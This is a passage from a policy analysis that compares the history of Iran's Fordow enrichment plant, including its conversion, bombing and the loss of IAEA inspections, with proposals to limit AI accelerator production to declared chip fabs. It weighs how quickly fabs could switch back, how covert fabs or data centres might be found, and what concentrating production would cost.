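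On 5 November 2019, Rouhani announced that Iran would put uranium gas into the centrifuges at Fordow. A cylinder of the gas arrived from Natanz the next day, and by 9 November, four days after the announcement, Iran was enriching uranium there. Later that month the United States said it would end the Fordow waiver on 15 December.

TVEL suspended its work in early December. It said Iran was enriching uranium in the same room as the isotope cascades, and that traces of uranium hexafluoride in the air and on equipment would make the isotopes unfit for medical use. Before TVEL could resume, Iran would have to dismantle the enrichment cascades and clean the room and equipment thoroughly. World Nuclear News reported a more political explanation from Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, who said Russia was pausing to study the consequences of the American measures and was not abandoning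 the project. The contamination was a real obstacle, but the loss of the waiver might have stopped the work anyway. After nearly three years, TVEL had not finished either cascade.

Iran began enriching to 20% at Fordow in January 2021, using the 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges the deal had left there. In November 2022 it began enriching to 60% with the newer and much faster IR-6. In the summer of 2024 it installed eight more cascades of IR-6s, about 1,400 machines, in the wing it had stripped under the deal. By December 2024 the IAEA expected Fordow alone to produce more than 34 kg of 60% enriched uranium a month.

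Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American bombers dropped 12 of the largest bunker-busting bombs in the US arsenal on Fordow. France, Germany and the United Kingdom then used a clause in the Security Council's 2015 resolution that let any participant in the deal restore the earlier UN sanctions without facing a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid.

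The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war. In June, Israeli and American officials told the Jerusalem Post that huge mounds of rubble covered the uranium at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan (*US lobbying for draft resolution*). The 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and inspectors had still not returned to either by mid-November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), so nobody outside Iran has been able to check how much of Fordow survives.

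### The talks of 2026

The old dispute over closing the sites resumed during the war. American negotiators wanted Iran to dismantle Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, while Iran insisted on keeping one of them open, according to i24NEWS's *US and Iran zero in on four nuclear issues* (2026), which summarised a New York Times report. The United States also wanted Iran to suspend enrichment for 20 years, and Iran offered ten. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes*, drawing on the same report, added that American officials expected to settle on 15 years, the length of the original rule limiting enrichment to Natanz.

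Trump signed an interim agreement with Iran on 17 June. It required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived sanctions on its oil, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The two governments left the rest of the nuclear programme to two months of further talks (AP, *Interim US-Iran Deal Leaves Tehran's Nuclear Future Unresolved*, 2026). The agreement collapsed soon afterwards. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reported in November that the United States was now asking for nuclear concessions upfront.

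American demands may have softened since June. *US sets new demands for Iran deal* (2026), the Dominican Republic Post's reprint of an Al Jazeera article, reports that Vice President JD Vance asked in October for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity, and that some experts took this as a retreat from demanding that Iran give up enrichment altogether. In November Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) described a plan by Qatar and Pakistan to cap enrichment at 3.67%, the 2015 level. The Sputnik report may be unreliable, because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying another broadcaster's anonymous sources.

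No public account of these proposals names a site where Iran could enrich. The closest thing to one is Iran's demand in June to keep one plant, which would amount to a new sole-location rule if the United States accepted it. *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) reports that Iran also sent a proposal in early November. The official who disclosed it to Reuters would not describe its contents, but said Iran would discuss it only after Washington had met seven demands. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that as of 4 December the two sides had no direct talks planned, mainly because of such preconditions.

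### Did the conversion fail?

Critics of the deal can point to November 2019, when Iran restarted Fordow in four days. It could do so because it still had centrifuges in place, with two cascades already spinning, and it later used the same machines to enrich uranium to 20%. On this reading, conversion gave the plant a new name but left it able to enrich uranium.

Defenders of conversion can point out that inspectors found no uranium at Fordow in the previous 46 months, including the 18 months after the United States left the deal. When Iran broke the rule, its president announced it first and inspectors confirmed it within days. So the inspections worked, and conversion lasted until Iran stopped receiving the sanctions relief it had accepted in exchange.

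The number of machines left at Fordow helps in judging between these views. Making a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,500 IR-1s running for a year. Natanz was allowed 5,060, and Fordow's 1,044 were about a fifth as many again:

Natanz alone: 4,500 ÷ 5,060 ≈ 0.89 years, or 10.7 months

Natanz and Fordow: 4,500 ÷ 6,104 ≈ 0.74 years, or 8.8 months

Fordow's machines would therefore have shortened the breakout time by at most two months. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because Iran would first have had to refit the uranium pipes on the two isotope cascades. The spare centrifuges stored at Natanz were a bigger risk, since there were over 12 times as many of them as Fordow had kept.

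Removing the last 1,044 centrifuges would have delayed Iran in 2019, but probably only by months. Iran could have brought others out of storage, and in 2024 it refilled the stripped wing with machines it had built itself. Those newer machines, not the ones left over from the deal, produced Fordow's 60% uranium.

Fordow's tunnels would have been much harder to replace than its centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA that construction at Fordow began in 2007, and the first uranium went into the centrifuges at the end of 2011. Blocking the tunnels in 2016 might therefore have set Iran back about four years if it had wanted another plant as deep. This makes Netanyahu's objection stronger for the tunnels than for the centrifuges.

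The limits on Iran's uranium stock mattered even more. They had kept a breakout at Fordow years away, but by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Enriching enough of that further for one bomb takes only about 60 units of separative work, so the same 1,044 old centrifuges could in theory have done it in three and a half weeks.

On balance, the record favours the defenders. The leftover machines made Iran's first steps easier, but they did not cause the American withdrawal or Iran's response to it. Nobody can know whether Iran would have kept the rule until 2031 if the United States had stayed. Both sides tend to overlook how little the research centre achieved. By 2019 Iran had almost no working isotope business at Fordow to lose, and the little it was building depended on a Russian company and an American waiver.

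A chip line barred from making AI accelerators could break the rule without losing any of its paying customers. Enriching uranium at Fordow spoiled the isotope work in the same room, but making accelerators would not spoil phone chips. The owner could make both side by side and lose only the wafers it diverted to accelerators, unless other governments imposed a penalty.

### How quickly a fab could switch back

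Suppose a government leaves a chip agreement and orders a barred line to make accelerators. The time it needs has three parts:

time to first accelerators = time to undo the restriction + time on the line + time for packaging and assembly

Fabrication takes about three months. A common industry rule of thumb is that wafers need roughly one to one and a half days for each layer that has its own mask, including the waiting time between machines, so a chip with 80 such layers would take 96 days at 1.2 days a layer. Fabs can finish urgent wafers in perhaps two months by giving them priority at every machine, but only for a small share of production. Packaging and assembly take another 10 to 16 weeks.

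Destroying a set of masks might delay the first accelerators by only a week or two. An electron-beam machine needs roughly half a day to write one of the finest masks, so four machines could write 80 in about ten days. With inspection and repair, a full set would probably take several weeks. However, the line could start as soon as it had the first few masks, since it would not need the last ones until about three months later.

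The table ranks the main restrictions by how long they would take to undo. The times are rough estimates that assume the government already has a suitable design, memory and packaging capacity.

| Restriction on the line | Time to undo it | First finished accelerators | Could phone chips continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain designs, with masks at hand | Hours | 5 to 7 months | Yes |
| Accelerator masks sealed in the fab | Hours | 5 to 7 months | Yes |
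| Accelerator masks destroyed | 1 to 2 weeks for the first masks | 5 to 8 months | Yes |
| Line shut down, tools left in place | 6 weeks or more | 7 months or more | No |
| EUV machines removed and stored nearby | About 6 months | About a year | Not at the leading edge |
| Fab dismantled | 3 years or more | Nearly 4 years | No |

The figure for restarting a fab after a shutdown comes from Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, which lost power during a winter storm in February 2021 and needed about six weeks to return to near-normal production. A line that had been shut down for years would take longer, because technicians would have to repair and recalibrate hundreds of tools.

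The estimate for removed tools is based on ASML's largest EUV machine, which takes about 250 engineers six months to install. Older models should be faster to install. For a dismantled fab, the best guide is TSMC's first plant in Arizona, which broke ground in April 2021 and began volume production in late 2024. A country that had kept its engineers and process recipes might rebuild faster, but it would have to buy back most of its equipment.

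Seals on masks are useful for detection but add almost no delay, because a government that has left the agreement can cut them. The monitoring of the pipework that Iran kept in storage at Fordow worked the same way.

Removing tools would hold a chipmaker back much longer than removing centrifuges held back Iran, because Iran could build more centrifuges but no chipmaker can build an EUV machine. If inspectors shipped its EUV machines to another country, the owner might never get replacements. At a line without EUV, like SMIC's, inspectors would have to remove many more of the older lithography machines.

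Negotiators could remove most of Fordow's machines because the permitted work, producing isotopes, needed only 348 of them. But a phone-chip line needs nearly all its tools. The owner could undo, within weeks, every restriction in the table that allows phone-chip production to continue, and the longer-lasting restrictions would end phone-chip production too. So the closest a fab could come to Fordow's partial dismantling is to remove some tools and accept fewer chips of every kind.

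Even so, a fab with no physical restrictions would need about five months to deliver its first accelerators, while Fordow was enriching within days. The fab would need longer if it didn't already have a suitable design. Engineers design each chip for one company's process, and moving a design from TSMC to Intel or Samsung has usually taken a year or more. An agreement could forbid owners of barred lines from preparing accelerator designs, but inspectors would be unlikely to find a hidden design file.

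Dismantling makes more sense at the packaging stage, after chips leave the fab, because the equipment there is more specific to AI. A country with only barred lines could agree to have no plants that attach high-bandwidth memory to processors. It would lose few phone chips, and if it left the agreement, it would have to build that packaging capacity before it could make most kinds of accelerator. It could still make accelerators that don't need such memory, so its barred lines would still need inspections.

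### The case for closing lines

The most direct argument for closure is that outsiders can check it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* grades possible measures by how ready the technology is. It gives a verified fab shutdown the highest grade, meaning there is no technological hurdle, and suggests checking it with satellite images and electricity monitoring. Inspections of working fabs get the middle grade, meaning they need significant effort. Governments could keep checking a shutdown from outside even if the host country expelled every inspector.

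The paper uses this measure in a plan for a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. It argues that chip production suits a moratorium because fabs are expensive, large and fragile. A government would only have to establish that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips, which "rival states can independently verify with ease". The plan allows one country to impose the halt by itself as a last resort.

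Growth in computing power strengthens the case for acting early. The paper cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, at which point nine-tenths of it would be new, and a hundredfold by 2030. A moratorium at the start of those two years would prevent all of the tenfold growth, which a rule that only confined production to declared fabs would allow.

Scher and colleagues give another reason, although they do not choose this option. They expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with the same amount of computing more capable each year, potentially much more. A stock of chips that seems safe today could therefore become dangerous without growing. If governments cannot be sure of controlling algorithms, they have more reason to stop the stock from growing.

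Verification would be easy only if whole fabs closed. If governments banned only AI chips and let the same lines make phone processors, satellites would show a busy fab whichever chip it was making, so inspectors would still have to go inside, as Scher and colleagues accept. A ban that satellites could verify would have to cover phone and computer chips from every leading-edge line, including lines that had never made an AI chip.

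Electricity monitoring also has a limit. Much of a fab's power goes to keeping the air clean and the temperature steady, and an owner who hoped to restart would want to keep those systems running. Outsiders could easily recognise a fab that had shut down completely, but they might find it harder to tell whether one on standby was secretly processing a few boxes of wafers.

Closing fabs would also do nothing about the chips that already exist. *Technical Requirements* says a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or research. That seems optimistic. The draft treaty, which shares three of its four authors with *Technical Requirements*, came four months later and made restrictions on research central, because algorithms could keep improving on the chips already in use.

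Fordow also shows the risks of closing a site by force. The American bombs may have ended enrichment there more thoroughly than the conversion did, but inspectors could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, which they had been able to do before the attack. Iran's leaders also became less willing to bargain. In October 2026, President Masoud Pezeshkian complained that the country's enemies had attacked it three times following talks, the Dominican Republic Post reported. Bombing a fab would probably destroy the production line, since chip tools are delicate, but the attacking government might lose track of the finished chips and of the engineers who could build another line.

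Conversion and closure could also work in sequence. A barred line could keep making phone chips while inspectors had access, but would have to shut down if they lost it. A government that had just expelled the inspectors might well ignore this requirement, but satellites could show that the fab was still running, and other governments could call that a breach without proving what it was making. They would have about five months before the first accelerators were ready.

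## Could a fab be hidden from inspectors?

That five-month warning depends on other governments knowing where the production line is. An undeclared fab would give them no warning, and a site rule would restrict only the companies that obeyed it. Iran built one enrichment plant in secret and declared another that inspectors have never seen. A fab is much larger and harder to hide than either plant.

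### How Fordow came to light

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. Four days later, at a summit in Pittsburgh, Obama and the leaders of France and Britain announced that Iran had been building it secretly for several years. A senior White House official said that American intelligence had long known about the project. Michigan Public (2009) reported that the governments went public because Iran had found out that they knew.

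Iran said that work on Fordow, an enrichment plant in a tunnel on a military site, began in the second half of 2007. But satellite images obtained by the IAEA showed construction there in 2002 and 2004, and continuously from 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. Brannan concluded from commercial images that Iran started the enrichment plant itself between January 2006 and June 2007 (*Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*). Tunnel entrances were already visible on Google Earth in pictures from 2004 and 2005, but they probably had nothing to do with enrichment yet, and the pictures didn't show what the site was for.

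Iran told inspectors it wanted Fordow to keep enriching uranium if Natanz was attacked, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported. The IAEA replied that Iran's late declaration of the plant had made the agency less confident that no other plants were hidden, according to RIA Novosti (2009).

Western governments exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Fordow two years before it enriched any uranium. But intelligence agencies found the plant, not inspectors. A chip inspectorate would probably depend on intelligence agencies too, and they may keep a discovery secret for years to protect their sources.

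### The plant at Isfahan

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when Israel's attack began that morning. They have never seen the plant. In a confidential report in November 2026, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, Reuters reported.

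Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) reached the same conclusion. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". Inspectors cannot check this claim without knowing the plant's location.

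A change in the reporting rules helps explain why Iran declared the plant so late. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, a government must send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older version normally required it only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the stricter rule in February 2021, although the IAEA still considers it binding.

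A chip agreement would need the stricter kind of rule, because if a company had to declare a fab only when it started its first wafers, the building and most of the tools would already be in place. It would be better to require the declaration when the company decided to build, and to inspect the site before the tools arrived. The list of declared fabs would also need to give each one's exact location.

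### What satellites show at Pickaxe Mountain

Iran has been digging into a granite mountain two kilometres south of Natanz since 2020. It said that year that it was building a centrifuge assembly hall there to replace a workshop that saboteurs had probably destroyed. The IAEA has asked for information and access, but Iran has reportedly never replied.

*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, combines six years of radar images with sharper photographs. The radar showed more traffic on the site's roads in 2026 than in any earlier year. The photographs showed fresh concrete around the tunnel entrances and shrinking piles of excavated rock. Together they suggest that Iran has mostly finished digging and is now fitting out the inside.

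The images do not show what Iran is putting there. Israeli intelligence reportedly told the United States that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025, but CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. CSIS doubted that Iran was enriching uranium there yet, because security had not increased and the only visible vehicles were for construction. The tunnels might hold an assembly hall, an enrichment plant or weapons-related work. Even the usual depth estimate of 80 to 100 metres is uncertain, because it relies on the volume of excavated rock, which would be the same whether the tunnels ran down or sideways.

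*Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes a second site that raises the same problem, with new tunnels at Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security saw work there from December 2025 and at least four active tunnel entrances by November 2026. They could not rule out a nuclear purpose, while an analyst at another institute thought the site could be a missile base.

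Satellites are good at finding large construction projects but poor at identifying what happens underground. The Iran nuclear deal had a 24-day procedure for settling such questions at suspect sites, but it depended on the government eventually letting inspectors in.

### What inspectors lost after June 2025

The IAEA stopped its inspections in Iran when the bombing began on 13 June 2025, and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. An agreement signed in Cairo in September led to some visits to undamaged sites, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November. The attacks of February 2026 stopped inspections again. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

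The IAEA has lost "continuity of knowledge", its term for an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and how much there is. Before the attack it had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. It aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for 17 months. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that, as the strikes began, Iran told the agency it had taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials. Iran may therefore have moved some of the uranium before the bombs fell.

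The gap in the centrifuge records is older and may be harder to close. Since February 2021, inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges, and the IAEA can no longer say how many Iran has. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors were supposed to keep count of rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years, but they did so for only about five. Iran could now equip a secret plant with centrifuges that inspectors never recorded.

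If a country expelled chip inspectors, they would lose track of its new accelerators in much the same way. But the country could not secretly add many advanced fabs while it had to import the chipmaking machines.

### An enrichment hall and a fab compared

Fordow was small enough to fit inside a mountain. The underground halls at Natanz cover roughly 50,000 square metres and had room for about 50,000 centrifuges, so Fordow's 3,000 would have needed about 3,000 square metres. Modern centrifuge plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit. Even if Fordow's old machines used five times as much, together they would have drawn less than 100 kilowatts, about as much as a supermarket.

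The figures for fabs below are rounded from company announcements and industry estimates.

| | Hall the size of Fordow | Leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 3,000 m² | 58,000 m² of clean room in each phase of TSMC's main 3-nanometre site |
| Power | Under 100 kilowatts | 100 megawatts or more |
| Staff | Probably a few hundred at most | About 3,000 at TSMC in Arizona |
| Main equipment | 3,000 centrifuges, built in Iran | Hundreds of tools, mostly from five companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States |
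| EUV machines | None | Typically ten or more, all from ASML |

By these figures, a fab uses at least a thousand times as much power as Fordow and has about 20 times the floor space. One EUV machine draws about a megawatt, over ten times the estimate for all of Fordow. ASML ships fewer than 50 of these machines in a typical year. Each weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in dozens of containers and needs regular spare parts from ASML.

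Iran could make centrifuges in ordinary-looking workshops. Someone secretly buying carbon fibre or high-strength steel might be mistaken for an aircraft manufacturer, but nobody has an innocent reason to hide the purchase of an EUV machine. A fab also needs a steady supply of very pure gases and chemicals, and thousands of specialists whose former colleagues would notice where they had gone.

### How small could a secret fab be?

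A government evading an agreement would not need to match TSMC's scale or yield. At 38 working dies per wafer, the figure used earlier for a diverted line, 10,000 H100-class accelerators would require about 263 wafers. If each wafer needed 15 passes through an EUV machine that handles 100 wafers an hour, one machine could complete those passes in under two days. If only a tenth of the dies worked, it would take about ten days.

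So one missing EUV machine could be enough, and inspectors would have to account for every machine ever made.

The rest of the factory is harder to shrink. A line needs at least one of every kind of tool, even if most stand idle. Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops future chip processes, has about 12,000 square metres of clean room, which is perhaps a fair guide to the minimum. Scaled down from a full-size fab, a clean room that size would draw about 20 megawatts. A secret fab might therefore need four times Fordow's floor space and at least 200 times its power. It would also have to achieve usable yields without help from its suppliers, which has taken Intel and Samsung years even with their suppliers' full support.

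Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, which fits these numbers, though they give no estimate of a fab's size. They expect their conclusion to hold for the coming years. It would weaken as the computing power needed for a violation fell, because less complex fabs would then be enough. A government that accepted weaker chips could use an older process, do without EUV and buy used tools.

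### Hidden data centres come first

Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten argue, a secret fab would be larger and easier to find than a secret data centre that could break the same rule. They judge that satellites can reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, unless someone hides them deliberately. These data centres have far larger cooling plants than other buildings their size. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

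The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin, as they acknowledge. It comes from one researcher's program for recognising data centres, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They think even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if deliberately concealed, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

Falling costs could soon push forbidden projects below that limit. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100s today and its needs fell at that rate, it would need about 7,700 in a year and 590 in two. Its needs would probably fall more slowly, because Epoch AI measured the cost of running models, not training them, and part of the saving comes from better chips. But even if they fell only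 fourfold a year, the project would need about 6,000 H100s in two years.

Sixteen wafers, less than one full box, would supply the processors for 590 H100s. A fab that made only 16 wafers would still need a full set of tools, whereas a smaller project can use a smaller data centre. This is the best reason to think Koopmanschap and Barten are right that fabs are harder to hide than data centres.

A government that could hide some of its existing AI chips would have little need for a secret fab until those chips wore out or fell too far behind newer ones. Epoch AI's data include 1.12 million frontier AI chips in China without a named owner.

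### China's domestic supply chain

China is the hardest case for this argument because it is building replacements for nearly every foreign link in the supply chain, and its companies disclose little about the advanced ones. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made the processor in a new Huawei phone with a process called N+3, which is denser than the 7-nanometre process SMIC uses for Huawei's AI chips but less advanced than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. SMIC does not publish its capacity for either the 7-nanometre or the N+3 process. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, has been developing high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei announced its own version in September 2025.

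Outsiders have found several other plants but have not always been able to identify their owners. In 2023 the main American chip industry group warned that Huawei was acquiring and building fabs under other companies' names. In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three plants in Shenzhen that it linked to Huawei, one of them meant for 7-nanometre phone and AI chips. That August it reported plans for three fabs dedicated to Huawei's AI processors but could not establish who would own them. Huawei denied planning fabs of its own.

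These reports support the view that large fabs are hard to hide, since journalists could find them using commercial images and sources willing to talk. The reports are weaker evidence of what the fabs produce. As at Pickaxe Mountain, outsiders could see the buildings long before they knew much about the work inside.

China's EUV project stayed secret for longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory early that year. Some recruits worked under false names. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

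Those dates suggest that ASML's monopoly will not protect an agreement indefinitely. ASML can tell inspectors where its own machines went, but not how many a Chinese factory has built. An agreement would have to cover toolmakers as well as fabs, much as the Iran deal covered the workshops that made rotor tubes. Inspectors would need to start counting EUV machines before China could produce them in quantity, or their records would have the same gap as the IAEA's records of Iran's centrifuges.

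A secret Chinese fab would not need EUV lithography. Huawei's Ascend 910B die is about 665 mm², so about 80 fit on a wafer. At a yield of 30%, each wafer would give 24 working dies. Roughly two and a half dies match one H100, so matching 10,000 H100s would take about 1,000 wafers. China's fabs could print the dies on older lithography machines that they now use mostly to make lawful chips on processes such as 28-nanometre.

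Public knowledge of these lines in late 2026 still rests mainly on teardowns, satellite images, trade records and anonymous sources, though intelligence agencies presumably know more. On the public evidence, an unknown fab big enough to supply a frontier project seems unlikely, even in China. It would be easier to hide an accelerator line inside a fab thought to make chips for cars. Inspectors could find that line with the same checks they would use to detect diversion at a barred line, but only if the agreement let them into fabs that had never made chips near the leading edge.

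## What would concentration cost, and who would accept it?

Limiting production to declared fabs would have drawbacks even if every country complied. Fewer companies could make AI accelerators, so buyers would probably pay more, and an earthquake or blockade where those fabs are located would stop a larger share of the world's supply. Countries whose production lines were barred from making AI chips would lose business and want something in return.

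### Earthquakes, blockades and prices

Taiwan already makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues say TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in them. They add that most AI chips come from TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three plants can run.

In January 2025 a magnitude 6.4 earthquake shook TSMC's fabs in Tainan. The company estimated its losses at about NT$5.3 billion, or $160 million, and had the fabs running again within days. A stronger earthquake could stop them for months and ruin up to three months' work in progress.

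Suppose that each site independently has a 2% chance a year of a disaster that shuts it down. If one site makes all the world's accelerators, that is also the yearly chance of losing the entire supply. If four sites each make a quarter, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing at least one site rises to nearly 8%, while the chance of losing half the supply or more falls to about 0.2%.

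Dividing production among several sites protects supply only if one event cannot shut several of them. Many earthquakes that damaged Tainan would spare Hsinchu, about 200 km to the north, but a Chinese blockade would cut off both. Concentration would also leave an attacker fewer targets to hit, as it did for Israel and the United States when they bombed Natanz and Fordow. The locations of large fabs are already public, so an attacker would learn little from a published list, but destroying any fab on it would remove a larger share of production.

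People who want AI development to slow down may not mind an interruption in the supply of accelerators. But TSMC's lines also make phone and computer processors, so the damage would spread well beyond AI.

The owners of declared fabs would gain market power too. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that the shortage of advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). Such a shortage would normally send customers to Samsung and Intel. If those companies' lines were off limits, accelerator designers would have to wait for TSMC or outbid each other.

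Governments can use that kind of dependence as leverage. Some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, when a new American rule took effect. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC then suspended affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. China would have this in mind if negotiators asked it to accept a list of mostly TSMC fabs.

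### What a list would change at first

Supporters of a list can reply that production is already concentrated. If the list included every fab that now makes accelerators in volume, an earthquake in Tainan would do about as much damage as it would today. The harm the list would do therefore depends mainly on how far production would otherwise have spread to new sites.

In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned American investment by $100 billion to $265 billion (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*). Before that increase, it had expected about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips to end up in Arizona.

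Taiwan would still have the larger share. President Trump reportedly said that TSMC would double the size of its Arizona project and that the American share of the chip market would reach 50%. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, answered that TSMC was building or planning 16 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, and that the United States could never match that number (CNA's *台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026)). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan tech sector should shift to 'made with Taiwan' model* (2026) reports that some of Taiwan's own industry leaders urged companies in September to stop concentrating production at home.

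In October 2026 Japan's government approved TSMC's plan to make 3-nanometre chips at a second fab in Kumamoto from December 2028. The first phase would produce 6,000 wafers a month, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). At 40 usable dies per wafer, that would be enough for 120,000 two-die accelerators a month if the fab made nothing else. Leaving Kumamoto off a closed list of fabs would deprive Japan of a large domestic source of AI chips, while adding it would give inspectors another big site to watch.

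Negotiators could keep the list of declared fabs short and still spread the risk of disruption. Five fabs in four countries would need about as many inspectors as five fabs in Taiwan, and no single earthquake or blockade could stop them all. But each host country would have a working accelerator line if it decided to break the agreement. Iran's deal didn't involve this tradeoff because it covered one country, and nobody else depended on Natanz for fuel.

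### Phones, computers and memory

A production line barred from making accelerators could still make other chips, which could help phone and computer companies. TSMC's phone customers were due to take about 36,000 of its 3-nanometre wafers a month in 2026. If accelerators crowded these customers out of the declared fabs, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus would have good reason to offer them capacity.

The move would be slow, because designers would have to adapt their chips to the new company's process, and the new line might produce more defective chips at first. Replacing all of those phone wafers would take six times the capacity planned for Kumamoto's first phase.

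AI is already displacing other chip production, even without an agreement. TSMC has changed its plan for the second Kumamoto fab, which was originally going to make 48,000 wafers a month on 6- to 12-nanometre processes, and Newtalk links the change to expected demand for AI. TSMC also plans to stop making 12- to 16-nanometre chips at its first fab there, which will cut that fab's planned output from 55,000 wafers a month to 45,000. Lines barred from making AI chips could take some of the displaced work, but making a 16-nanometre chip on a leading-edge line is expensive.

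Limiting AI processor production to a list of fabs would not free any memory for other products, because an accelerator needs the same amount of memory wherever its processor is made. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, which takes up capacity that could otherwise make about 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Making 100,000 fewer Rubins would therefore free enough capacity for about 7 million phones.

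Samsung and SK Hynix are also upgrading their older Chinese fabs to make more advanced memory, partly to meet demand for AI, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), which cites Reuters. Those fabs are among several that already operate under rules about what a particular site can do.

### Rules already tied to fabs and their locations

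Taiwan limits which processes TSMC can use abroad. The government required overseas fabs to stay at least two generations behind those at home until it left the choice to companies (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*). In 2025 Premier Cho Jung-tai announced an "N-1" rule, which keeps overseas fabs at least one generation behind (TweakTown's *Taiwan government enforces 'silicon shield' by restricting TSMC from exporting high-end tech*). An amended law also lets officials reject or cancel overseas investments that harm national security or the economy (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*).

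By December 2025 the government was considering a return to a two-generation lag, or "N-2" (Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Considers Tighter Export Rules for Advanced Chip Manufacturing* (2025)). It isn't obvious how to count generations, and 3DTested's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware report, estimates that N-2 could mean a lag of two to four years. In July 2026 the Cabinet promised to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)), which either version of the rule would do. The Kumamoto fab should satisfy both versions, because TSMC plans to be using a process several generations newer in production by the time the fab opens.

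So a government can decide which processes a company uses at which sites, and the company will plan its investments around that decision. But Taiwan's rule doesn't restrict products, so TSMC's Arizona fab can make Nvidia accelerators because the process they use is old enough to be allowed abroad.

Under the US CHIPS Act of 2022, a company that accepts a subsidy for an American chip plant agrees not to expand advanced production significantly in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rules, adding clean-room or other physical space breaks this agreement if it raises an advanced fab's capacity by more than 5%. For older kinds of chips, the limit is generally 10%. The government can demand the whole subsidy back if a company breaks the rules. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron all accepted awards, which suggests chipmakers will agree to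 site-by-site limits on capacity if the payment is large enough.

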